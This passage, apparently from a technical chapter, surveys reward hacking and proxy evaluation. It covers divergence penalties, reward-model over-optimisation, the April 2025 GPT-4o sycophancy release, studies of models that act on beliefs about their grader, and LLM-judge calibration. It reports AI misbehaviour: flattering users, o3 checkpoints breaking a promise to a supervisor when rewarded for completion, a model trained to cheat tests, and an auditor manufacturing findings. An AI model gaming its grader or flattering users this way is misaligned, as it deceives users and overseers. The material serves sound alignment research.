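The insulin simulator shows why keeping a policy's actions similar to the base policy's isn't enough. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a policy that gives slightly smaller doses on average than the base policy would in the same situation, because the proxy penalises cost. The small differences add up, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on differences in actions stays small, since each dose is almost normal for the glucose level at that moment.

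They prove that this weakness is general. For any correlation r below 1 and any penalty that increases with the difference between the two policies' actions, there is an environment where some policy improves the penalised proxy but gets a lower true reward than the base policy. This holds for a broad family of difference measures that includes KL and χ².

The construction has a good situation and a bad one that no policy can leave. The proxy wrongly scores the bad one higher, but it agrees with the true reward in two other situations, which keeps the overall correlation positive. Suppose that at each step in the good situation, the base policy has a 1 percent chance of moving to the bad one and the new policy has a 2 percent chance. With a discount factor of 0.99, the new policy spends a third less discounted time in the good situation. If both probabilities shrink towards zero and the discount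 factor rises to match, the difference in the policies' actions nearly vanishes, but the new policy still spends about a third less discounted time there.

A classic result about imitation learning has the same cause. Suppose a policy trained to copy an expert makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as measured on the expert's data. If one mistake can lead the policy into unfamiliar situations from which it never recovers, a mistake at step t spoils all the remaining steps. The expected number of spoiled steps in a run of T steps is then about εT²/2, which grows with the square of the run's length. With one mistake in 10,000 steps, a run of 100 steps loses about half a step on average, while a run of 1,000 steps loses about 48. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's training method addresses this problem.

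None of this applies when a policy acts only once, as when a language model gives a single answer to a prompt. Its action can't affect which situation it faces next, so closeness in actions and closeness in occupancy are the same thing.

### Held-out error on robots

Robot developers face the same problem when they use held-out error as a proxy. They train a policy to imitate human demonstrations, then measure how much its actions differ from the demonstrator's in recordings held out from training. This takes far fewer resources than running the robot, but it tests the policy only in situations that the demonstrator reached.

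*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared policies' held-out error with their success in 930 attempts by a low-cost robot arm to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. The policies were of four kinds and were trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations. Within each kind, policies with lower error generally succeeded more often, but error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, error didn't predict success at all.

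Across the different kinds of policy, ranking by error nearly reversed the ranking by success. At 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90, whereas a useful error measure would have a negative correlation with success. Diffusion Policy had the lowest error but succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. Part of the reversal may come from the measure, because Cowling scored the policies over different numbers of future steps, and errors grow with distance into the future.

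Most of Diffusion Policy's failures occurred because the arm never left its resting position, which happened in 96 percent of its attempts. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure, because the human demonstrator always moved. Holding still can even improve a policy's score on them, because many recordings begin with a pause, when that is the correct action.

When Cowling cut these pauses from the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70, while held-out error looked slightly worse. (The two versions were scored on different frames, so their errors aren't strictly comparable.)

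Held-out error was much more informative once the arm had started. Two of the policies, SmolVLA and π0.5, had almost equal errors when scored over the same number of steps, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38 percent of all attempts and π0.5 in 73 percent. Among attempts in which the arm moved, the figures were 71 and 73 percent. The proxy worked where the policy's situations resembled the demonstrator's, and the failures came mostly from one situation that the recordings lacked. The test covered one task on one arm, in dimmer light than the demonstrations, so the size of the effect may not generalise.

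A better choice of held-out cases can improve the proxy. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that most of a demonstration is spent moving the arm between places, where many paths work equally well. Success depends on short moments such as the grasp. They used an AI agent to find these moments in video, measured error only there, and processed the predicted actions as the robot's software does when it runs.

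Across 27 simulated policies, the new measure had a rank correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for ordinary error. When the policies differed only in how much data they had trained on, ordinary error was badly misleading because it rose with success (+0.90), while the new measure's correlation was −0.70. For tasks absent from training, the correlations were −0.69 for the new measure and −0.36 for ordinary error. Huang and colleagues don't propose the measure as a replacement for running the robot. The critical moments it uses come from successful demonstrations, so it probably couldn't detect an arm that never starts.

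### What the guarantee requires

The chi-squared bound has a similar gap. If the new policy does something that the base policy never does, χ² is infinite, and the correlation puts no limit on how bad Y can be. In practice, Laidlaw and colleagues cap the penalty and discard the most extreme 1 percent of ratios at each end when estimating χ², because very large values made training unstable. This weakens the penalty on unfamiliar behaviour, where the bound most depends on it.

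A team must also know r, the correlation with a goal that it can't normally measure. In theory r determines the strength of the penalty, but Laidlaw and colleagues instead tried a range of strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward. Nobody could do this outside a simulator. The choice matters a lot, as the results for the χ² occupancy penalty in traffic show:

| Penalty strength (λ) | Median true reward, thousands |
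|---|---|
| 0.00001 | −54.35 |
| 0.00002 | −1.35 |
| 0.00004 | −1.15 |
| 0.0001 | −1.38 |
| 0.0002 | −1.85 |

With a penalty of 0.00002, the median looks good, but the standard deviation across the five runs was about 30, so some of them must have failed badly. Stronger penalties produced less improvement but still beat the base policy's −2.28. This suggests that a team that doesn't know r should choose a strong penalty. The theory supports this, because when λ equals σ_M, any policy that scores at least as well as the base policy on the penalised proxy has at least as high a true reward, however weak the correlation.

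This advice failed in insulin dosing. At λ = σ_M, the strongest setting tested, the same kind of penalty produced a median true reward of −113.3 thousand, well below the base policy's −72.6 thousand. The theorem is still correct, but it assumes that the algorithm uses the true divergence and finds a policy at least as good as its starting policy. The actual training only approximates both conditions.

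### Training against the worst possible goal

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but treat the true reward as an opponent's choice. They consider every possible Y that has correlation r with the proxy on the base policy's data. For each candidate policy, they find the Y under which it does worst, and they train the policy to do as well as possible in that case. The worst case has an exact formula, which is a sharper bound:

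```
ΔY ≥ r·ΔM − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − ΔM²)
```

The new term, −ΔM², removes the part of the shift that the proxy accounts for. When someone filters answers by polish, the proxy accounts for the whole shift, so χ² − ΔM² is zero and the bound equals the actual change, +0.8. For the policy trained to polish everything, the bound improves only from −1.0 to −0.9, because most of that shift is in checking, which the proxy doesn't measure.

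Liu and colleagues reran the simulators with their method and with the earlier occupancy penalty. They found that the penalty's discriminator had been trained too little, so the resulting policies still visited some situations that the base policy never reached. They also tested a version of the penalty with a better-trained discriminator, and a variant of their own method that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. Their base policies differ from the earlier ones, so the true rewards below can't be compared with those in the earlier table.

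| Method | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 |
| Earlier occupancy penalty | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 |
| The same, with a better-trained discriminator | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 |
| Worst-case training | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 |
| Worst-case training with known features | −675 | −9.90 | not tested |

In this rerun, the earlier penalty did not prevent reward hacking in the epidemic simulator, where the policy did worse than the base policy. Worst-case training did better than the base policy in all three simulators but lost some of the improvement in traffic.

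Its main advantage is in the worst case. In traffic, the lowest true reward consistent with the assumed correlation rose from about 19,600 standard deviations below the base policy's average to 268 below. In the epidemic, it rose from about 5.3 million below to 63 below, and in insulin dosing, from 27.5 below to 1.7 below. These figures exclude situations the base policy never visited.

All of the bounds are still negative, so none of these policies was guaranteed to do better than the base policy. In traffic, the policy from worst-case training improved the true reward by about 12.7 standard deviations. The bound there was far too low, and a team that required a positive bound before deploying would have rejected a good policy.

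Worst-case training still requires a value for r. Liu and colleagues tried nine values, from 0.1 to 0.9, and in the traffic simulator seven of them produced a policy worse than the base policy. They chose the value with the best worst-case result, which doesn't require the true reward. The resulting policy beat the base policy in each of the three simulators. For insulin dosing, however, its true reward was −48.2 thousand, while the best value of r gave −33.3 thousand.

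They also suggest estimating r directly, by measuring the true reward on a sample of the base policy's behaviour and using the lower end of the confidence interval. A safety team with labelled validation data could do this without labels from the new policy. But the estimate can't account for a harm that doesn't appear in the sample. In the epidemic rerun, the base policy had the same average, −12.01, on the proxy and on the true reward. The two rewards differ only in political costs, so the base policy must have incurred almost none. A labelled sample of its behaviour would probably show a correlation close to 1, and the formula for λ would then give almost no penalty.

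## Learned reward models for language models

The simulators came with a formula for the true reward, but nobody can write one for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models collect human judgements and fit a reward model to them. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes the canonical recipe, which comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022). Developers fine-tune a language model on human demonstrations, train a reward model on human comparisons, and then use reinforcement learning to optimize the language model against the reward model.

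The fine-tuned model is the base policy, π₀. It writes two answers to each prompt, and a labeller picks the better one. The reward model gives every prompt and answer a score M. Fitting it means choosing scores that make the labellers' choices as likely as possible under the Bradley–Terry model:

```
P(labeller prefers a₁ to a₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(M(x, a₂) − M(x, a₁)))
```

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73 percent of comparisons, and an answer that scores two points higher should win 88 percent. These percentages depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change them.

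Training then looks for a policy π₁ with a high average score, minus a penalty β times the KL divergence from π₀. The exact solution is

```
π₁(a | x) ∝ π₀(a | x) · exp(M(x, a) / β)
```

With β = 0.1, one extra point of reward makes an answer about 22,000 times as likely relative to other answers, even if the point is a scoring error.

A selection diagram for this set-up, drawn here for illustration, uses Z for the labeller's judgement:

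```
X → A            the model answers the prompt
X → Z, A → Z     a labeller judges the answer
X → M, A → M     the reward model scores the answer
X → Y, A → Y     the answer helps or harms the user
S → A            training changes the answers
```

If labellers judge new answers by the same standards as old ones, no S node points at Z. The prompt and the answer together then block every path from S to Z and to Y, so the expected judgement of a given answer to a given prompt carries over. The diagram therefore passes the test, but coverage fails for answers that π₀ hardly ever wrote. The team never learned the expected judgement of those answers, so M is extrapolating when it scores them.

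A reward model's extrapolation often depends on superficial features. Wang and colleagues use the term "survivor features" for traits, such as length and deferential formatting, that remain when a complicated judgement is reduced to one number. These features are easier to produce than better reasoning, so training tends to produce more of them.

### The coverage-ratio bound

Suppose for now that labellers are right, so that the only errors are the reward model's. Put M and Y on the same scale from 0 to 1, and let ε be the average size of M − Y on the base policy's answers. A policy's coverage ratio is the largest factor by which it makes any answer more likely than π₀ does:

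```
C(π) = max over x, a of  π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)
```

An error that averages ε under π₀ averages at most C(π)·ε under π. Now let π* be the best policy and π₁ the policy with the highest average score. The regret is the outcome that the team loses by ending up with π₁:

```
E*[Y] − E₁[Y] = E*[Y − M] + (E*[M] − E₁[M]) + E₁[M − Y]
              ≤ C(π*)·ε   +        0         + C(π₁)·ε
```

The middle term is at most zero because no policy scores higher than π₁. Regret is therefore at most ε times the sum of the two coverage ratios. The bound includes the ratio for π* because the reward model may underrate the best answers, so that training never finds them, and the ratio for π₁ because the reward model may overrate the answers training finds.

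With an average error of 0.01, the bound gives:

| Ratio for the best policy | Ratio for the trained policy | Regret is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 45 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 95 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 17,300 | 173 |

Regret can't exceed 1 on this scale, so the bounds in the last two rows give no guarantee. A language model can reach the figure of 17,300 through small changes to each token (a word or piece of a word). If a policy makes each token in a 200-token answer just 5 percent more likely than π₀ did, the whole answer becomes about 17,300 times as likely, since 1.05²⁰⁰ is about 17,300. Picking the best of 16 answers is much safer because it can't make any answer more than 16 times as likely, so the average score overstates the average outcome by at most 0.16.

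The bound is pessimistic, but a reward model can come close to it. Suppose a reward model scores every answer correctly except those in an odd style, which make up one in 1,000 of the base policy's answers. Those answers are worthless, but the model gives them the maximum score of 1. Its average error on the base policy's answers is 0.001, and it ranks at least 99.8 percent of random pairs correctly. If the best ordinary answers score 0.9, a policy trained without a penalty will write in the odd style every time, and the regret is 0.9.

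The obvious remedy is to label the new policy's answers and refit the reward model. Lambert describes modern training as many rounds in which the policy generates new answers and a reward model or language-model judge scores them. The new answers improve coverage only if someone also checks them against human judgement.

### Low error, high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, asked which training data would rule out such a failure, which they call an error-regret mismatch. They measure regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. They call a data distribution safe for a given error ε and regret L if every reward model with an average error of at most ε on those data leads to a policy with regret below L.

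Their first theorem is encouraging. If the data give every situation and action some probability, then a small enough error guarantees low regret. How small depends on the rarest case. For a single decision, the sufficient condition in its most favourable form is

```
ε < (probability of the rarest prompt-answer pair) × L / √2
```

If the rarest pair makes up one millionth of the data and regret must stay below 10 percent, the average error must be below about 7 in 100 million. Fluri and colleagues show that the general condition cannot be relaxed by more than a factor of √2.

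Teams normally start with data they already have and an error they can achieve. For any fixed error ε, a data distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and the things it does together make up less than a fraction ε of the data. This is because a reward model can overrate everything that policy does and still have an average error below ε.

Sometimes no data distribution is safe. Suppose there are 100 bad policies that have no behaviour in common. Whatever the data, at least one of these policies accounts for no more than 1 percent of it, so a reward model with an average error of 1 percent could still overrate that policy completely. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri argues that this is realistic for chatbots, because a model can answer a dangerous question in many styles. One of the examples is a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space, a style labellers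 will rarely have seen.

The standard recipe includes a KL penalty for leaving the base policy, but Fluri and colleagues prove that it is still unsafe whenever each prompt has at least one bad answer that π₀ is sufficiently unlikely to give. Suppose π₀ gives a bad answer once in a billion times, β is 0.1 and all other answers have equal scores. By the formula for π₁, overrating the bad answer by about 2.5 points is enough to make it 99 percent of the new policy's output. On the base policy's data, that mistake adds about 2.5 billionths of a point to the average error.

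This result is consistent with the chi-squared bound, which does guarantee something for an imperfect proxy, because the bound takes the measured distance between the policies as given and this result does not. In the example, the KL divergence is only about 20, but the chi-squared divergence is about a billion, far too large for the bound to guarantee anything. The bound also compares the trained policy with π₀, so a policy that never moves from π₀ satisfies it, while regret compares the trained policy with the best possible one. Fluri and colleagues' positive theorem for penalised training also makes only a comparison with the base policy: if the error is small enough, the trained policy has lower regret.

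The theorems don't establish how often the bad case occurs, because a single perverse reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, however unlikely anyone is to end up with it. Fluri acknowledges in a summary that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and leaves open how many real failures, such as jailbreaks, come from this source. The theorems show that a low held-out error doesn't guarantee a good policy, but not that a typical reward model with a low error will produce a bad one.

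### Over-optimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic study of what happens in practice when policies are optimised against a learned reward model. Human labels were too expensive for the number of comparisons needed, so a large "gold" reward model replaced the human labellers. The team trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

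The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, simple formulas fitted the gold score well:

```
best of n:                d · (k − c·d)
reinforcement learning:   d · (k − c·log d)
```

The constants k and c depend on the reward model and on the method. For best of n with k = 1 and c = 0.1, the gold score peaks at d = 5 and returns to its starting value at d = 10, although the proxy score is higher there than at any smaller d. Larger proxy models led to higher gold scores. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score that reinforcement learning reached at a given distance, so in these experiments it worked much like stopping early.

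The language models were small by today's standards, and the gold model was itself a learned score, so the curves show how one reward model diverges from another but not the errors the two share. Still, they changed the practical question from whether a reward model is accurate to how far a team can optimize a policy against it.

### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the trained policy

Evidence from 2025 suggests that benchmark accuracy can help a team rule out bad reward models without training a policy on each one, but is little help in choosing among the rest. In tests by Malik and colleagues, accuracy predicted the results of picking the best of several answers much better than it predicted the results of training. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen and colleagues (2025) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy, and reward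 models with similar accuracy produced quite different policies.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* gives another reason besides coverage. Training depends on differences between the scores of the policy's own answers. A reward model that ranks three answers perfectly but scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 provides almost no training signal, and a less accurate one that spreads the scores out may improve the policy faster. The spread also depends on the policy. The same reward model can give one language model's answers very different scores and another's nearly identical ones, which a benchmark with a fixed set of answers can't detect.

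A reward model's success in training one policy is limited evidence that it will work for another. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues took reward models learned alongside one agent and used them to train new agents from scratch, which often failed. The experiments used small simulated control tasks, not language models, but the reason for the failures seems general. The first agent's behaviour had determined what data the reward model was trained on.

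Whether a reward scores outputs singly or by comparison can also affect how easily a policy exploits it. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first tried two rewards that judged each investigation on its own. Training against these rewards exposed their flaws, as the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it hadn't established. A reward that compared two investigations of the same target was harder to exploit, although the team also had to include harmless targets to keep false alarms low.

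### Heavy-tailed errors

Even an accurately measured average error does not show how the errors are distributed. Suppose M equals Y plus an independent error, and the team keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. If Y and the error are both normal, as in the earlier example of regressional Goodhart, half of every gain in score is a gain in Y.

If the error has a heavy tail, huge errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. For example, the chance of an error above t might be 1/t³ for t ≥ 1, while Y still follows a standard normal distribution. Among ten answers, the largest error is typically about 2 and the best Y about 1.5, so the score still helps. Among a million answers, the largest error is about 100 and the best Y about 5. The highest-scoring answer is then almost always the one with the largest error, and on average its Y is no better than a random answer's.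 As n grows, the average Y of the highest-scoring answer therefore rises at first and then falls back to where it started.

A KL penalty helps little here. With the same tail, answers with an error above 10,000 have a probability of one in a trillion under π₀. If a new policy gives such answers 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by at least about 100 points while its average outcome stays the same. Its KL divergence from π₀ is only 0.22, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100 million, so a chi-squared penalty would penalize the change heavily.

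Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. When a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high scores with almost no KL divergence from the base policy, yet are no more useful than it. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of the outcome, loosening the KL penalty does make the policy more useful. The authors also searched for extreme scores in open reward models, and the results were consistent with light tails. Heavy tails are therefore a hazard to check for, but they are not yet an established explanation of why reward models fail.

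Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a stronger conclusion from formal results of this kind. They argue that the true goal plausibly gets worse by default as the proxy improves, that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a limit on optimisation. The claim about the breaking point is hard to dispute when a team has only the proxy. But a team that keeps collecting human judgements during training doesn't need to know the point in advance, because it can see when the judgements stop improving. This works only for harms that the judges can recognise.

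### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

Human judges sometimes miss things, and then the judgement, Z, differs from the outcome, Y. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and published an account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, in May.

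According to that account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This signal is informative because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

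An invented example shows how a useful signal can do this. A flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 0.5 higher on thumbs feedback. If training uses only the primary signal, it removes flattery. If the primary signal is weighted at 60 percent and thumbs feedback at 40 percent, flattery gains 0.02 overall (−0.18 + 0.20), and training promotes it even though neither signal has become less accurate.

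Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who got the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, so it had to weigh these impressions against the positive results. It released the model because of those results, and later called this the wrong decision.

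The A/B test avoids most of the problems in this section. It used the new policy's own answers, so coverage was not an issue, and it assigned users to models at random (randomising S in the diagram), so it measured the real effect of switching. But it recorded whether users liked the answers, which is close to what the new signal had rewarded. A drug trial that measures only the surrogate endpoint has the same defect. Fresh data from the new policy help only if somebody measures Y on them, or at least something that training didn't optimise.

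OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B tests look good.

### Policies that model their grader

In all of these cases the policy drifts towards whatever scores well, without needing any notion of a score. A capable model may also form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, a test suite or a monitor.

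Ordinary validation can't distinguish a reward-seeking model from a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, because both give the same answers. In the diagram, the model's belief about its grader is another cause of A. If that belief changes, S points at A even though nobody has retrained the model.

To measure the effect, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's belief about the grader's preference and held everything else as constant as they could. They fine-tuned the model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that treated the preference as fact. They didn't state it in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it or take it for a test. The documents described what the grader rewards but not how AI models behave, so that the model would have no behaviour to imitate.

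Teaching a single belief proved ambiguous. A model that learns that the grader likes a coding style may adopt it because it infers that users like it too. The team therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite pairs of beliefs. In one copy, the grader prefers style f and the users prefer the alternative. In the other, the preferences are swapped. The measure is

```
grader gap = rate of f (grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative)
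           − rate of f (grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f)
```

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. The researchers set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that should matter little, a fictional EU law. Most tests concerned matters of taste in Python code, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

They first checked the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a known party. On short Python tasks, every version's gaps favoured the party it was trained to please. The method also identified a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. Its grader gap averaged 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, reports a much smaller change in a second cheating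 model, based on Kimi K2.5. According to Redwood, that model's tendency to cheat was also weaker.

The main experiment used checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap tended to grow from the early to the late checkpoints, while the gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. The growth was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

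In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't complete the task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 percent | 24 percent |
| Late | 87 percent | 9 percent |

If tested only while it believed that honesty was rewarded, the late checkpoint would have seemed more honest than the early one. The result shows how the model responds to a belief, but it doesn't measure how often o3 lies in use. The late checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before the researchers taught it anything.

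Reading the model's reasoning can only partly replace such a test. On evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent. Adding training cases where the grader and the developers disagree may not help either, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's judgment still gets the reward.

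Højmark and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the method. In some environments the models seldom recalled the implanted beliefs, and the documents could favour one party in ways that nobody noticed. The finding may also not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The results may differ because of how the two models were trained, or how well they learned the beliefs.

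Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) studies why reinforcement learning makes some traits more common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote it with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on several training pipelines. A separate post about a toy model of reward-seeking, *Physics of RL*, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

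In a simplified, invented example, a strategy's odds relative to doing the task as intended grow tenfold for every 100 training rounds in which it is rewarded. A trick that works on only one kind of task starts at odds of 1 to 100, and general reward-seeking starts at 1 to 100,000. After 1,000 rounds on that one kind of task, the trick is still 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking. If the 1,000 rounds are instead split evenly across ten kinds of task, each with its own trick, each trick is rewarded in only 100 rounds and reaches odds of 1 to 10. Reward-seeking is rewarded in all 1,000 rounds and reaches odds of 100,000 to 1.

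Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking that is less likely at the start still dominates by the end if training has enough extra variety. Lambert puts the number of environments in current agentic training at around a million. If the hypothesis holds outside toy models, the variety developers add to make their models more capable also makes those models more likely to behave well only where they expect a grader to reward them.

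## Language-model judges checked policy by policy

After training a policy, developers often grade its answers with a language-model judge, a model they prompt to rate each answer, for example from 0 to 100. A judge is cheap and fast, but its errors can depend on the style of the answers, which a new policy may change. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) presents a way to test whether a judge's validation carries over to a new policy, using a small number of expensive labels collected on that policy's own answers.

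### Calibrating the judge

Let M be the judge's score, Y the expensive label and Z the length of the answer. The method borrows the surrogate index from economics, where Susan Athey and colleagues proposed it in 2019 for predicting long-term outcomes from short-term measurements. Here the index is a calibration function learned on labelled answers from the base policy π₀:

```
f(m, z) ≈ E[Y | M = m, Z = z]     under π₀
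```

To fit f, Landesberg and Narayan first fit a smooth function that predicts the label from the judge's score and the answer's length. They include length because judges often give longer answers higher scores regardless of quality. They then rank the answers by this prediction and use isotonic regression, which finds the never-decreasing function closest to the labels. Suppose four equal groups of answers, from lowest to highest prediction, have average labels of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8. The middle two are in the wrong order, so the method assigns both groups their average, 0.4. The overall average is still 0.45, so the calibrated scores match the labels on average in the labelled sample.

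Outside the range of labelled scores, f is flat and gives the team no information. Landesberg and Narayan advise against reporting a policy's average quality if more than 5 percent of its scores fall outside that range.

### The error under a new policy

For any new policy π₁, the error of the calibrated average is

```
E₁[Y] − E₁[f(M, Z)] = E₁[Y − f(M, Z)]
```

This holds exactly and without assumptions, because the difference between two averages is the average difference. The team can compute the average of f on as many new answers as it likes, so the only unknown is the right-hand side, the mean residual. Mean transport is the condition that the mean residual is zero. The team tests this condition by labeling a random sample of π₁'s answers and running a t-test on the residuals. If the test rejects, the team either recalibrates on labels from that policy or declines to state how good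 the policy is.

A nonzero residual can have two sources. Writing μ₀ and μ₁ for the true expected label at each score and length under the two policies,

```
E₁[Y − f] = E₁[μ₁ − μ₀] + E₁[μ₀ − f]
```

The term in μ₁ − μ₀ is the failure of transport, meaning the same score now goes with a different label. The other term is the error in fitting f, which shrinks as the team labels more of the base policy's answers.

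Mean transport is weaker than Prentice's criterion, which would require the outcome to be independent of the policy given the score and length. Errors in opposite directions may cancel in the mean.

Landesberg and Narayan draw a causal diagram with dashed arrows for a possible change in the relation between score and label. Redrawn as a selection diagram for a change of policy, it looks like this:

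```
X → A, S → A      the prompt and the policy determine the answer
X → M, A → M      the judge scores the answer
X → Y, A → Y      a stronger grader labels the answer
S ⇢ (M, Y)        dashed: a given score may go with a different label
```

The dashed arrow marks a consequence of S → A, because conditioning on score and length, like conditioning on a toxicity score, leaves the path S → A → Y open. The arrow isn't an extra mechanism, since they specify that the policy has no effect on the label once the prompt and answer are fixed.

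### Five policies on 4,961 prompts

The main experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B with an ordinary system prompt. The other policies were the same model with a new random seed, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, the 70B model with a modified prompt about choosing the best of many parallel universes, and the 70B model with instructions to confuse and mislead the user. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much per answer, provided the labels.

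With labels for 5 percent of the prompts, the calibrated scores ranked 99 percent of policy pairs correctly. The average over all sample sizes and label shares was 94 percent. Raw judge scores ranked 91 percent of pairs correctly, so calibration added little to the ranking. The task was also fairly easy, because four of the ten pairs included the deliberately bad policy.

Calibration mattered far more for estimating how good each policy was. Nominal 95 percent confidence intervals built from raw judge scores contained the true average 0 percent of the time. Calibrating the scores but treating f as known exactly raised that share to between 15 and 52 percent. Landesberg and Narayan reached about 95 percent by refitting f on 2,000 resampled datasets and adding the average residual of the labelled answers to each estimate. These figures exclude the unhelpful policy.

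The reseeded model, the larger model and the model with the modified prompt passed the audit. The unhelpful policy failed with a mean residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the calibrated judge rated its answers far too highly. Landesberg and Narayan say that this didn't affect the ranking, because the policy's corrected score of about 0.48 was well below the others' 0.75. But if 0.48 is the corrected score, the uncorrected one was about 0.79, which would have put the unhelpful policy first. Given how accurate the rankings were, 0.48 is more likely to be the uncorrected score.

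A smaller experiment on Python problems used a more objective Y, whether the code passed its unit tests. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and Landesberg and Narayan calibrated it on code written by GPT-4o. Two other GPT-4o policies, with different prompts, passed the audit. A deliberately buggy policy failed by −0.28, and 31 percent of its answers scored below the base policy's tenth percentile, where there were few labels to calibrate on. GPT-4o mini also failed, by −0.065, when it judged its own code. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to self-preference, but it may also have other causes, since GPT-4o mini had a lower pass rate than the base policy (81 percent against 87 percent).

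### Why reweighting old logs failed

A team that already has scored answers from the base policy π₀ might try to evaluate a new policy π₁ without running it. The standard method gives each logged answer the weight π₁(a | x)/π₀(a | x), so that answers the new policy is more likely to give count for more. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures how evenly the weight is spread. The raw weights are extremely uneven for long answers, so Landesberg and Narayan replaced them with smoothed weights based on the judge's score.

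| New policy | Effective sample size, raw weights | Effective sample size, smoothed weights | Logged answers typical of the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new seed | 26% | 99% | 80% |
| Modified prompt | 0.6% | 95% | 49% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82% | 19% |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 85% | 26% |

Smoothing produced high effective sample sizes, but the estimates ordered only 47 percent of policy pairs correctly, about as good as a coin toss. The effective sample size measures how equal the weights are, not whether the old answers resemble the new ones. When it is 95 percent of the actual sample size, weights that average 1 have a variance of only about 0.05, so reweighting hardly changes the data. The estimate for any policy is then close to the base policy's own average.

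The last column of the table shows target-typicality coverage, a better diagnostic. The team computes how improbable each answer is per token under the new policy and finds the cut-off that admits 90 percent of the new policy's own answers. Coverage is the share of logged answers that also meet that cut-off. Landesberg and Narayan recommend using logs only when coverage is at least 70 percent, and only the reseeded model reached that level.

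They also prove a lower limit on the standard error of any estimate from n reweighted answers:

```
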